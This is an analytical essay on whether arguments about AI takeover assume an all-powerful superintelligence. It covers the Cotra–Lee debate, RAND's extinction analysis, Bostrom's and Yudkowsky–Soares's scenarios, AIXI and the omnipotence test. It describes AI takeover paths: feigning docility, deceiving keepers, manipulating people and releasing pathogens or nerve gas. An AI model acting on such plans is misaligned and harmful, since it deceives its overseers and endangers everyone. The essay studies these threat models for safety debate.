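# Assumed omnipotence of superintelligence, and the reply that a smarter system would find a way

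## What is the dispute about?

Some researchers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world or kill everyone. Many objections to this are practical. For instance, the machine would need electricity and spare parts, and somebody would have to supply them. Defenders of the argument have specific answers to some of these objections. They also have a general answer, the smarter-system reply, which is that a much smarter system would find a way past the obstacle, even though no human can say how today. The dispute is over how much this reply can prove.

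The dispute tends to come up in conversations like this one. One person describes a future in which an AI system releases a plague that kills every human. A second person asks who would then run the power stations, since the system needs electricity and the grid would fail without repair crews. The first person has no plan for the power stations, but answers that the system would be far cleverer than either of them and would have worked that out before releasing the plague.

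Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss the same question at greater length and with more knowledge in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes about AI in the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra wants to know when AI systems will be self-sufficient, meaning that they could keep growing their population with their own robots, mines, power plants and chip factories after every human had died. She thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. But he grants that enough smart AI "would figure something out", though he adds that this might take decades.

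### Superintelligence, existential risk and threat models

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". *Hyper Intelligence*, a page from the engineers' association IEEE, uses almost the same wording and explains that "virtually all" excludes systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, such as chess programs. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) makes a sensible exception for tasks that humans already do about as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses. All these definitions compare the system with humans. They set no upper limit on its abilities, but they do not imply that its power is unlimited.

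An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another loss from which humanity's prospects could never recover. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with which abilities and resources, and by which steps. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes an analysis of this kind. He is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy. He and two colleagues asked whether an AI system could cause extinction by nuclear war, disease or climate change. They judged that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse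 gases could make the planet uninhabitable. They concluded that the system would need four things to succeed: extinction as its objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the means to carry on without human support, which is what the critic in the opening conversation was asking about.

A threat model is meant to let people dispute each of its steps. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory disputes the choice of extinction as the test. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everybody. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. It could also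 keep engineers working at the power stations, so the need for human workers counts fully only against scenarios in which people die before machines can replace them.

### Intelligence and power

In this debate, intelligence is skill at finding good plans, and power is being able to carry them out. The two are easy to confuse because people who have one often have the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* expresses the difference with the formula "Power is ability plus opportunity". A brilliant engineer in a locked cell still has her ability but has little opportunity to use it.

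Critics of the takeover argument rely on this distinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), writes that without human cooperation an artificial mind with a will to power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent system instantly thinks of a faster microprocessor to run on. It then has to get the chip made, which requires a fabrication plant, materials from all over the world, filtered air, a great deal of energy, and time.

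The illustration is good, but it does not show that the system would stay in the vat. People acquire opportunity partly by being clever, and a machine might do the same. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it could break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed done. Nielsen thinks the important question is how much power a superintelligence confers, whether on its user or on itself, since an obedient machine serving a doomsday cult could also do enormous damage. The distinction therefore leaves the outcome open, but it requires anyone who describes a takeover to explain how the system gets from plans to power, including which people it uses and how it pays or deceives them, instead of treating power as part of the plans.

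### Omnipotent, unbounded, superior

Critics often accuse people who warn about superintelligence of believing in an all-powerful machine. Pinker says they treat intelligence as "a miraculous elixir with the power to solve any problem, attain any goal". In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), Neil Chilson accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, of assuming that greater intelligence and speed turn directly into "omnipotent control". Whether the accusation is fair depends on which of several different descriptions of superintelligence it is aimed at.

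Theologians have thought about omnipotence the longest. Descartes held that God could draw a square circle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all Western philosophers and theologians since Aquinas have held that God could not. Aquinas argues in *Summa Theologica* that power concerns possible things, so "God can do all things" means that God can do all things that are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short argument for this. If an agent could bring about an impossible state of affairs, then that state of affairs could obtain, so it would not be impossible. An omnipotent being in the classical sense is therefore one that can do whatever is logically possible.

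That is still far more than any machine could do. A classically omnipotent being could make a stone fall upwards or send a message faster than light, because logic forbids neither. As far as anyone knows, physics rules out faster-than-light messages for everyone else. Defenders of the takeover argument do not generally claim that a machine could break the laws of physics, so the charge of omnipotence usually misdescribes what they assert.

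An unbounded agent is an idealised agent with no limit on computation, knowledge or available actions. Theorists use it as physicists use a frictionless plane, to study one question in isolation. The idealisation removes limits on thinking and gaps in knowledge, but it does not remove the rules of the agent's world. An unbounded chess player with only its king left cannot give checkmate, because the rules do not allow a lone king to do so. Nobody could build an unbounded agent, and results about one apply to real machines only with further argument.

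The system that Bostrom's definition describes is superior to us but limited. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines such a system making paperclips ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a person). The writer expects it to buy good equipment, use economies of scale and put its factories near energy and raw materials, as human managers do, "just smarter, faster, and more efficient". This may well underrate the system, which could invent processes with no human precedent and have limits far above ours. But it would still have limits, and for any particular obstacle one can ask whether the system could overcome it.

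The critics' better point is that an argument can depend on omnipotence even if the person making it never asserts it. A defender may agree that a superintelligence has limits, but answer each limit a critic names by saying that the system is superintelligent. After enough of these answers, the system has no limits left.

### A weak form and a strong form

The reply that a smarter system would find a way has a weak form and a strong form, and people switch between them without noticing. The weak form is that our failure to see a way past an obstacle is poor evidence that there is none. The strong form is that a smarter system would find a way, so we can ignore the obstacle.

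Nielsen states the weak form carefully. He writes that we should expect to fail to anticipate what a superintelligence could do, since it will perceive possibilities that we do not. His claim is about our ability to predict, and he does not conclude that everything we might want to rule out is therefore possible. In the same essay he takes seriously the objection that factors other than intelligence hold science back. He believes a superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

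The Existential Risk Observatory also begins from the weak form. It complains that RAND's researchers tried to predict the behaviour of "something vastly smarter than they are" and gave no reason why the system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, germs and greenhouse gases. This is a fair criticism of RAND's method, since examining three means of killing cannot rule out a fourth. One reader commented that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory replied that a system already in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. With these examples, it went beyond the claim that the system would be smarter and began a threat model of its own. It gives only a sketch of how the system would gain control in the first place, in which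 the system manipulates the media and hires helpers.

The person in the opening conversation used the strong form, "It would have worked that out," which gives an engineer nothing to check. They could have argued instead that solar panels keep producing power for years with little attention, that the world has a large stock of chips, and that the system could prepare one well-supplied site before doing anything drastic. These claims may be wrong, but an engineer could check them.

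### Existence, discovery, execution

What makes the strong form so hard to assess is that it packs three claims into one sentence. A way past the obstacle exists; the system would find it; and the system could carry it out with the time and resources it has. The claims can be true or false separately, and the evidence for one may have no bearing on the next. If success requires all of them, the chance of success is a product:

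P(success) = P(a way exists) × P(the system finds it, if it exists) × P(the system carries it out, if it has found it)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns these factors probabilities of 95%, 80% and 30%. The product is about 23%. A person who has thought hard only about the first factor, and found it nearly certain, will greatly overestimate the product.

A substitute for the people who run the power stations seems possible in principle. People are physical systems and they keep the grid running now, so some arrangement of matter can do the work. Cotra and Lee do not really disagree about this. Lee wonders whether the human body has advantages that steel and plastic cannot match, such as a finger that heals after a cut. That would make a substitute harder to build, and perhaps quite unlike a robot, but not impossible. Cotra thinks small self-replicating machines, partly modelled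 on biology, might even come before an adequate workforce of robots.

Discovery is uncertain because some of the knowledge is not in any book. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or else that the systems will have become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on what the systems will have had the chance to learn before the humans are gone, and greater intelligence alone does not guarantee either one.

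The two of them disagree most about execution. The work is physical and spread all over the world. An essay in Understanding AI mentions overhead power lines, underground fibre-optic cables, delivery trucks and failing servers, and points out that few if any robots have the dexterity for such jobs. The forum post *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?* puts the world's energy workforce in 2022 at 67 million people, 32 million of them in fossil fuels. Not all of them keep data centres running, and Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people across all industries. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid robot that really matches a human worker to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable copies of it. A superintelligence might shorten that, but its designs would still have to be made in factories, which it would first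 have to build or commandeer.

Cotra and Lee also treat the obstacle as a quantity that changes. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI production chain and track how many humans it needs each year. If it needs a million, a takeover that kills everyone would also destroy the system. If the number falls to a thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Lee doubts that a thousand could ever be enough, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. He thinks tens of millions is more likely. They could settle much of this by counting the people needed, without knowing what a superintelligence is thinking.

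### What counts as evidence

The weak form relies on the general rule that an observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio between these two likelihoods determines how far a reasonable person should move from her initial probability. A wet street in the morning is evidence that it rained overnight, because streets are nearly always wet after rain and mostly dry without it. In a town where lorries wash the streets every night, a wet street is no evidence of rain, because it would be wet in either case.

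In the opening conversation, neither speaker can describe a way to keep the power stations running, and the critic takes this as evidence that no way exists. A defender who uses the weak form is in effect making the same point as the lorry example, that two people in conversation would fail to see a way whether or not there was one. That is surely right about those two people, but it is much less clear that the world's power engineers would still miss a way after a year of study. How much a failed search by experts should count as evidence depends on the case.

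The rule also implies that the weak form can add little. If a person gave the takeover story a 5% chance before she heard about the power stations, and the defender persuades her that the objection is no evidence, she should go back to 5%, not up to 50%. To go above 5%, she would need an observation that is more likely if the system can do without humans than if it cannot, such as a substation that robots had kept in repair for a year with no human on the site.

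## Which scenarios treat a superintelligence as all-powerful, and for what purpose?

Enormously powerful machines appear in forecasts of what AI might do, in mathematical models, and in rules for designing safe systems. The forecasts generally keep the machine within the laws of physics. The models and design rules assume more power, in one case omnipotence, but their inventors do not claim that such a machine will ever exist. To judge whether an assumption goes too far, we therefore need to know its purpose.

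### Bostrom's takeover scenario

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that a machine has the goal of taking over the world and asks whether it could. He lists six "superpowers" that would help it: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that hacks better than any living person does not meet this standard if the world's security engineers, working together, can still keep it out. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. It would reach that level by redesigning itself repeatedly, with each version better at redesign than the last.

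In Bostrom's story, programmers build a system that can improve itself a little with their help. When it becomes better than they are at designing AI, its abilities increase rapidly. It prepares in secret, pretending to be docile, and perhaps talks its keepers into giving it an internet connection. It earns or steals money and finds people to act for it. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it may begin with a strike against humanity, using microscopic factories it has already spread across the planet to release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that hunt people down. Bostrom adds that a machine with the technology superpower could probably devise more effective ways of killing.

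That aside protects the conclusion from criticism of the example. If a chemist showed that the tiny factories could never make enough nerve gas, a reader who remembered the aside would not be troubled, since the machine would do something better anyway. Bostrom treats the whole scenario the same way. He calls the details unknowable and says that a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the machine could get its way. But a scenario sets that bound only if it would work, so the chemist's objection would matter. It would remove the bound, though it would not show that every other method of killing fails too.

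Bostrom also stipulates that the machine does not adopt a plan so stupid that even we could foresee its failure. This is sensible advice to storytellers, because it rules out plots in which the machine loses through an obvious oversight. But the stipulation leaves open whether the machine has a plan that would work. A clever machine without one would wait, cooperate, or settle for less than control of the world.

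Bostrom's superintelligence is not omnipotent. The speed of light limits how many stars its probes could ever reach. He calculates that they could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half that speed, and about 2 × 10^20 at 99% of it, before the expansion of the universe put the rest permanently out of reach. He also assumes that the machine has no rivals of similar intelligence and that nobody has arranged effective safety measures in advance. But within these limits, he expects intelligence to yield power very easily. He thinks one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get the machine through its secret preparations, whereas Pinker's brain in a vat would need the cooperation of a great many people.

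The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputes this step from intelligence to power. Bostrom observes that a fairly small improvement on the brains of other animals gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that the machine may be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants are presumably much smarter than mice but have never had much power over them. Davis offers this only as a possibility, but one jump in power in one species is too little evidence to rule it out.

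### The story of Sable

The first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill us, the second tells a story of how it might happen, and the third says what to do about it. The story is about Sable, an AI system owned by a fictional company called Galvanic.

Sable starts out far from all-powerful. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling, a set of notes for a video version, mentions that Sable's makers set it a large collection of mathematics problems. It reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which the best systems of the time did not do but might plausibly do within a few years. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the story is meant to show that even a system comparable to a "moderately genius human" would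 beat us, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than we do and work around the clock. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable's decisive move is to release a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to AI for the cures. This partly answers the objection about the power stations, since survivors would have a reason to keep Sable running.

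*Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, says the story "isn't a prediction". It adds that each turn in a story can be plausible while the whole path is very unlikely. (A story with ten turns, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true.) *Why did you pick this setup?* says that the story is set close to the present because that is easier to write, and that the book's case rests on the arguments in its first part. It also sketches other ways the story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough, and AI systems gradually spread through the economy until they could push humans aside if they tried. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that the story comes with "appropriate caveats".

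These are proper disclaimers, so finding holes in Sable's virus does not refute the book, and finding the virus convincing is not evidence for the book's argument that we would lose. The authors think that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because so many paths lead to it, and that ten or a hundred stories would have been more persuasive than one. How much the extra stories add depends on how they are related. If a machine has ten independent routes to victory, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If all ten rely on the same step, which has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that any route works cannot be more than 10%, and adding ninety more stories with that step does not raise the limit. Doing without human labour may be such a step.

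Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly answer the charge that the machine is magical. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections the book addresses, and they do not claim that it could. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they explain that the last chapter of the story shows technology "close to the physical limits", and that the ending is their best guess at what physics allows. They admit that the particular inventions are speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get near the limits by some means. For the earlier part, in which Sable expands, they were aiming for an "especially slow and comprehensible" version among the plausible ones, according to the book's website.

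The authors assume that a superintelligence would find and build nearly the best technology that physics permits, which is a great deal but less than omnipotence. This is easier to believe of a machine that has already won and can experiment indefinitely than of one that is still hiding from its makers and using their computers. Reviewers disagree about how well the book shows that a hostile AI would succeed. Lawfare lists this among three questions that the authors leave unsettled. The reviewer for The Argument considers it the strongest part of their case, but complains that they barely argue for another assumption, that nobody can build a system superintelligent at answering questions without also giving it long-term goals.

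### AIXI and the stamp collector

AIXI is an unbounded agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It exists only as mathematics. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is simply a number, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can in a world about which it initially knows nothing. To do this it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It discards the programs that contradict its observations so far, and it gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more than complicated ones. It then scores each possible plan:

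score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

The sum runs over all the remaining programs q. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would earn if q were the true description of the world. A plan can include instructions for later, such as "if the door is locked, try the window". AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, observes what happens and calculates again.

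Suppose only two programs are left, and one is three bits shorter than the other. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times as much weight. A plan that earns 5 in the shorter program's world and nothing in the other scores 8 × 5 = 40. A plan that earns 4 in the shorter program's world and 20 in the other scores 8 × 4 + 20 = 52, so AIXI prefers the second plan.

No computer could run AIXI's full calculation, because it covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify in advance all the ones that run for ever without producing anything. Theorists study AIXI anyway because it precisely defines an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. They can then ask how such a learner would behave, for instance whether it would seize control of the channel that delivers its reward. But AIXI is not all-powerful, because it has to learn about the world by observing it and can take only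 the actions its designer provides.

The YouTube presenter Rob Miles uses a less technical idealisation, the stamp collector, in a video for the channel Computerphile. A man who collects stamps builds a machine with an internet connection and an accurate model of the world. The machine goes through every sequence of data it could send in a year, predicts how many stamps each would bring in, and sends the one with the highest total. Buying stamps at online auctions scores reasonably well, tricking other collectors into posting him their stamps scores better, and taking over the world's printers scores better still. People, like stamps, consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so the highest-scoring sequences would turn people into stamps.

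Nobody could build this machine as described. A single packet of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum size on the internet, can have around 10^3,612 different contents, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Miles can still use the machine to show what follows from a goal when the machine is good enough at pursuing it, and ignoring the limits on its intelligence helps him do that. The stamp collector harms people because its goal gives it no reason to leave them alone, even though nobody told it to hate them.

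The stamp collector scenario assumes discovery and execution, since the machine finds any sequence of internet traffic that works and knows in advance that it will work. The only open question is whether any year's worth of traffic would really turn the population into stamps. The scenario is a good argument that a harmless-sounding goal gives no protection against a very capable machine, but it offers no evidence about how capable any machine will be.

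### The omnipotence test

Only a design rule treats a superintelligence as literally all-powerful. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, published on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about the safety of advanced AI, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. If the system would then do harm, he says they should treat this as a bug, however sure they are that it will never have such powers. A system that fails the test would hurt us if it could, and only its lack of knowledge and power prevents it.

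As an illustration, he supposes that NASA discovers its rocket software would crash, and the engines explode, whenever four planets lined up in a certain way. The engineers would call this a serious bug even if the next such alignment were a hundred years off. Wherever the planets are, a correct program does not blow up the rocket, so the failure shows that the engineers have handled some general case wrongly, and the same mistake may cause trouble in more common conditions.

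Watching an AI system for sudden gains in power and pressing a pause button works only if a human can react in time. A design that passed the test would have the system itself detect the gain and pause until somebody had approved the new ability. Similarly, a list of forbidden plans fails as soon as the system finds a harmful plan that is not on the list, whereas a system limited to a short list of approved plans stays within it even when many new options open up. In both cases, Yudkowsky wants to avoid basing safety on a guess about what the machine cannot do.

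Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the secret key, and often that she can get messages of her choosing encrypted. They do this because designs leak and clerks make mistakes, and because a cipher that survives a strong attacker will also survive a weak one. But they usually limit the attacker's power, which the omnipotence test does not. Most modern ciphers are secure only against an attacker who lacks the computing power to try every possible key. An attacker who could bring about any outcome would know the key, so no cipher would pass the test. The NASA example is persuasive partly because repairing the software is presumably possible and cheap. Nobody has yet shown how to build a generally intelligent system that would be safe with unlimited power, so a rule against building anything that fails the test may turn out to be a rule against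 building such systems at all. Yudkowsky might not regard that as a defect, since he wants the world to stop building them.

On the same Arbital page that imagines an omnipotent machine, he also calls estimating an agent's actual capabilities "a reasonable project" and gives such estimates a place in the second line of defence. For instance, after designing a system that does not want secret contact with the outside world, the builders might put its hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design has failed. The enclosure has to work only against a system with realistic powers, one that cannot violate the laws of physics as we understand them.

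In the discussion below the article, a commenter called Paul considers whether an AI system made of many parts must be safe even if one part became omniscient while the others did not. He thinks this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and he does not expect large gaps in ability to open up without the other parts noticing. Yudkowsky's general argument would be that if a system fails when the gap is large enough, we have no reason to trust that the real gap will be small. Paul does not find this compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

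Yudkowsky answers that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead. It should detect the gap and either limit that part or shut itself down, and he asks what other mechanism would make it safe. Another participant remarks that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, not safe. This seems right, and the two positions are closer than they look. Someone has to decide how large a gap should trigger a shutdown, and Paul says designers can sometimes supply that kind of figure. If they can, they have a tested limit like those engineers use all the time. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's caution is the better policy.

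### Taking a worst case for a forecast

An engineer might design a bridge to hold a queue of fully loaded lorries in every lane during a gale without predicting that this will happen. The city would be foolish to plan next month's traffic around such a queue, or to tell the engineer to use thinner steel because nobody has ever seen one.

People make both mistakes about superintelligence. The reason they are mistakes is easiest to see if one splits the chance of a catastrophe into two factors:

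P(catastrophe) = P(the system gains enough power) × P(it does harm, if it has that power)

The omnipotence test concerns the second factor, the chance of catastrophe if the system gains enough power. Suppose a system fails the test badly and we put this factor at 90%. If the system has a 2% chance of gaining enough power, the chance of catastrophe is 1.8%. If it has a 60% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 54%. The test result is the same in both cases, so to estimate the system's chance of gaining power we need evidence about its abilities, the defences against it and the help it would get.

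People can slip from one purpose to the other in a single conversation. A designer says, "Assume that it can get past any lock we build," and her colleague agrees that this is prudent. An hour later somebody proposes a better lock, and the colleague objects that it is pointless because the system can get past any lock. The colleague has dropped the word "assume" and turned a rule for designing the system into a claim about what it will do. Some critics make the opposite mistake. They correctly observe that no machine will be omnipotent, but then conclude that nobody needs to worry about a machine that would do harm if it were. Such a machine may also do harm with a moderate amount of power.

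### The "god scenario"

A person can know that an all-powerful machine is only one possibility and still think about little else. Michael Wulfsohn, who did research for AI Impacts, describes doing this himself in *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018). The "god scenario" is the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability at "much less than 50%". Yet he hardly thought about the alternatives, such as AI improving slowly, people keeping control of it, or human-level AI taking hundreds of years. He paid them lip service and did not want them to be true.

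He says candidly that the idea drew him partly because he liked science fiction and valued intelligence so highly that much of his self-esteem rested on it. The idea terrified him, but it also thrilled him, as Superman thrills an audience. His professional background had also accustomed him to worrying about improbable but serious threats. He moved past the idea mostly by working on other scenarios, which he had to imagine in detail when he studied AI safety as a problem of international cooperation. Conversations with colleagues also helped, as did an *Economist* report, though he rejected most of its arguments. In reply to a reader, he says the outcome he now finds most likely, and worries about most, is that several world powers get advanced AI at about the same time, humans stay in control of it, and our present institutions survive with all their faults.

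This is one man's recollection, and Wulfsohn says he has no basis for concluding that the same attraction has led other people into bad decisions. One commenter claims that by then most people working on the problem did not believe in an extreme version of the god scenario, although many on the fringes of the community had not realised this. The account is valuable because it shows that he could give a moderate probability when asked and still spend his time as if it were close to 100%. Asking people for their probabilities would not have revealed this, but asking which scenarios they had worked through in detail might have.

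Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, objects more directly to the assumption of omnipotence in *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft he posted for comment and decided not to publish as it stood. When he asks what a superintelligence could really do, the answer he hears is "pretty much anything". The people he calls prophets seem to him to believe that intelligence approaches omnipotence as it increases without limit, which he does not find obvious. Optimists about technology hold a similar-sounding view. Crawford quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable "given the right knowledge", and he concedes that the more faith one has in human ingenuity, the more one should fear the same ability in a machine. But Deutsch claims only that such knowledge exists, which leaves open who will acquire it and how long that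 will take.

One reader replied that the machine need not be omnipotent or all-knowing, only more capable than anything humanity can muster against it. This is a good answer to the charge of omnipotence, and a forecast that relies on it has to assume much less than the god scenario does. Its defender still has to show how large the advantage would be and what it would consist of, and here people easily go back to assuming omnipotence. On the forum LessWrong, where Crawford also posted *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a commenter imagines that it should be "fairly easy" for an AI to talk most people into going along with whatever it wants. He gives no evidence that an AI would have this extraordinary power.

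Crawford thinks that empires won their wars less through raw intelligence than through the science, infrastructure and wealth that intelligence had built up over generations, and that a new AI would start without these. The same commenter replies that an AI with internet access would start with all of human knowledge. That exaggerates, since the internet lacks the unwritten factory knowledge that Lee describes, but it does contain much of the science. The AI would still have to acquire the infrastructure and wealth.

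## Why expect a smarter system to find ways that we cannot see?

There is a serious argument behind the reply that a smarter system would find a way, though the reply can sound like a refusal to answer. People often know who will win a contest without knowing how. There are also far more ways of doing things than anyone can list, and humans are unlikely to be near the best possible at finding them. These premises are all at least partly true, and most of the disagreement is about how much follows from them.

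### Predicting the result without the moves

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account, in which he concludes that extrapolation breaks down once a story contains minds greater than ours. Vinge told Strange Horizons that an author can get around this problem by having a disaster throw civilisation back to simpler technology, or by inventing regions of space where progress stops at a chosen level, as he did in his space operas.

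Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must be unable to predict all its moves. One reader objects that a person could work through the program's calculations on paper. This is possible in theory, but nobody could finish in time, so the principle concerns the predictions people can make while they still matter.

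In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that when he calls Kasparov a better chess player than Mr G, a lesser grandmaster, he means that Kasparov is more likely to win. He is not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same move for both in any given position. He compares this with being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. This is Vingean uncertainty, in which we cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can still predict that it will reach its goal.

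You can be unsure of every step and still be sure of the result. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. At each turn you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue chooses at random with those probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose you always give 90% to the move you think best and 10% to moves you think worse. In a game of forty moves, RandomBlue will play about four of the worse ones and will probably lose because of them. Deep Blue may depart from your favourite just as often, but because it has calculated that another move is better. Yudkowsky wrote about this pairing of unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes in *Expected Creative Surprises*. He contrasts "creative unpredictability" with the "noisy" kind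 in a line that Yampolskiy (2019) uses as an epigraph to *Unpredictability of AI*.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we cannot calculate a pinball's path either, yet we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and we don't conclude from this that gravity is intelligent. Another reader gave the good answer that you can work out where the ball will finish if you know how likely it is to bounce each way at each bumper. You could not predict Kasparov's win from the same probabilities for his moves, because you would also need to know that he is trying to win.

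A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, though not when the heating will come on. That seems right, but only if the heating is powerful enough. If the night is cold enough and the boiler small enough, the room will get colder even though the thermostat works perfectly. Yudkowsky's confidence about reaching the airport also depends on an assumption he does not mention, that a road goes there. If the only bridge on the way were down, they would not reach the airport, however well his friend planned the route. Vingean uncertainty is therefore a reason to expect that a capable agent will find a way if one exists within its means, but not a reason to expect that one exists.

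The same reader says we can predict that Kasparov will win because of his track record. A kind of system that does not yet exist has no such record in a contest for control of the world. A defender can reply that records are not the only evidence. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. But they could not tell from this whether it would beat the world champion, and it lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996. For a new kind of system, the best substitute for a track record in the large contest would be a record in smaller contests that resembled it.

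We also know what Kasparov wants at the chessboard, whereas we might not know what a superintelligence wants. *Vingean uncertainty* partly answers this problem with the example of an alien machine. If we found one that collected and distributed energy very efficiently, we could tell that somebody intelligent had designed it, even if we didn't know what the energy was for. Energy helps with almost any goal, so we might predict that a superintelligence would look for energy without knowing anything else about its aims. But to predict that it would get all the energy it wanted, we would need to know something about its means.

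### A world with more options than anyone can list

A road leads to the airport, but the defender needs some reason to think that there are also ways around the obstacles to a takeover. The usual reason is that the world is complicated. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and if we cannot easily use its known rules to prove that a result is out of reach. It ranks examples by richness, from noughts and crosses treated as pure logic, through chess and go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

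Anyone who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can force a draw, so a superintelligence would do no better at the game than a careful child. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows one exception. The machine would have options outside the rules if it could make some of its transistors work as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

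*Rich domain* mentions a real case of a machine finding a way that people would hardly have looked for. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection, made a clock circuit by turning transistors into a radio. But evolutionary algorithms work by trying a great many designs. A system that had to take over the world in secret could not practise in this way, because it might get no second chance after a visible failure.

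*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable when we cannot hold its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game but easily containable outside it, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock the pieces over. A program can also be uncontainable without being superior to us. If it searches where humans seldom look, it may keep surprising us while being less competent overall, and Yudkowsky thinks we can see most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way. The fact that a system surprises us is therefore not much evidence on its own that it would win.

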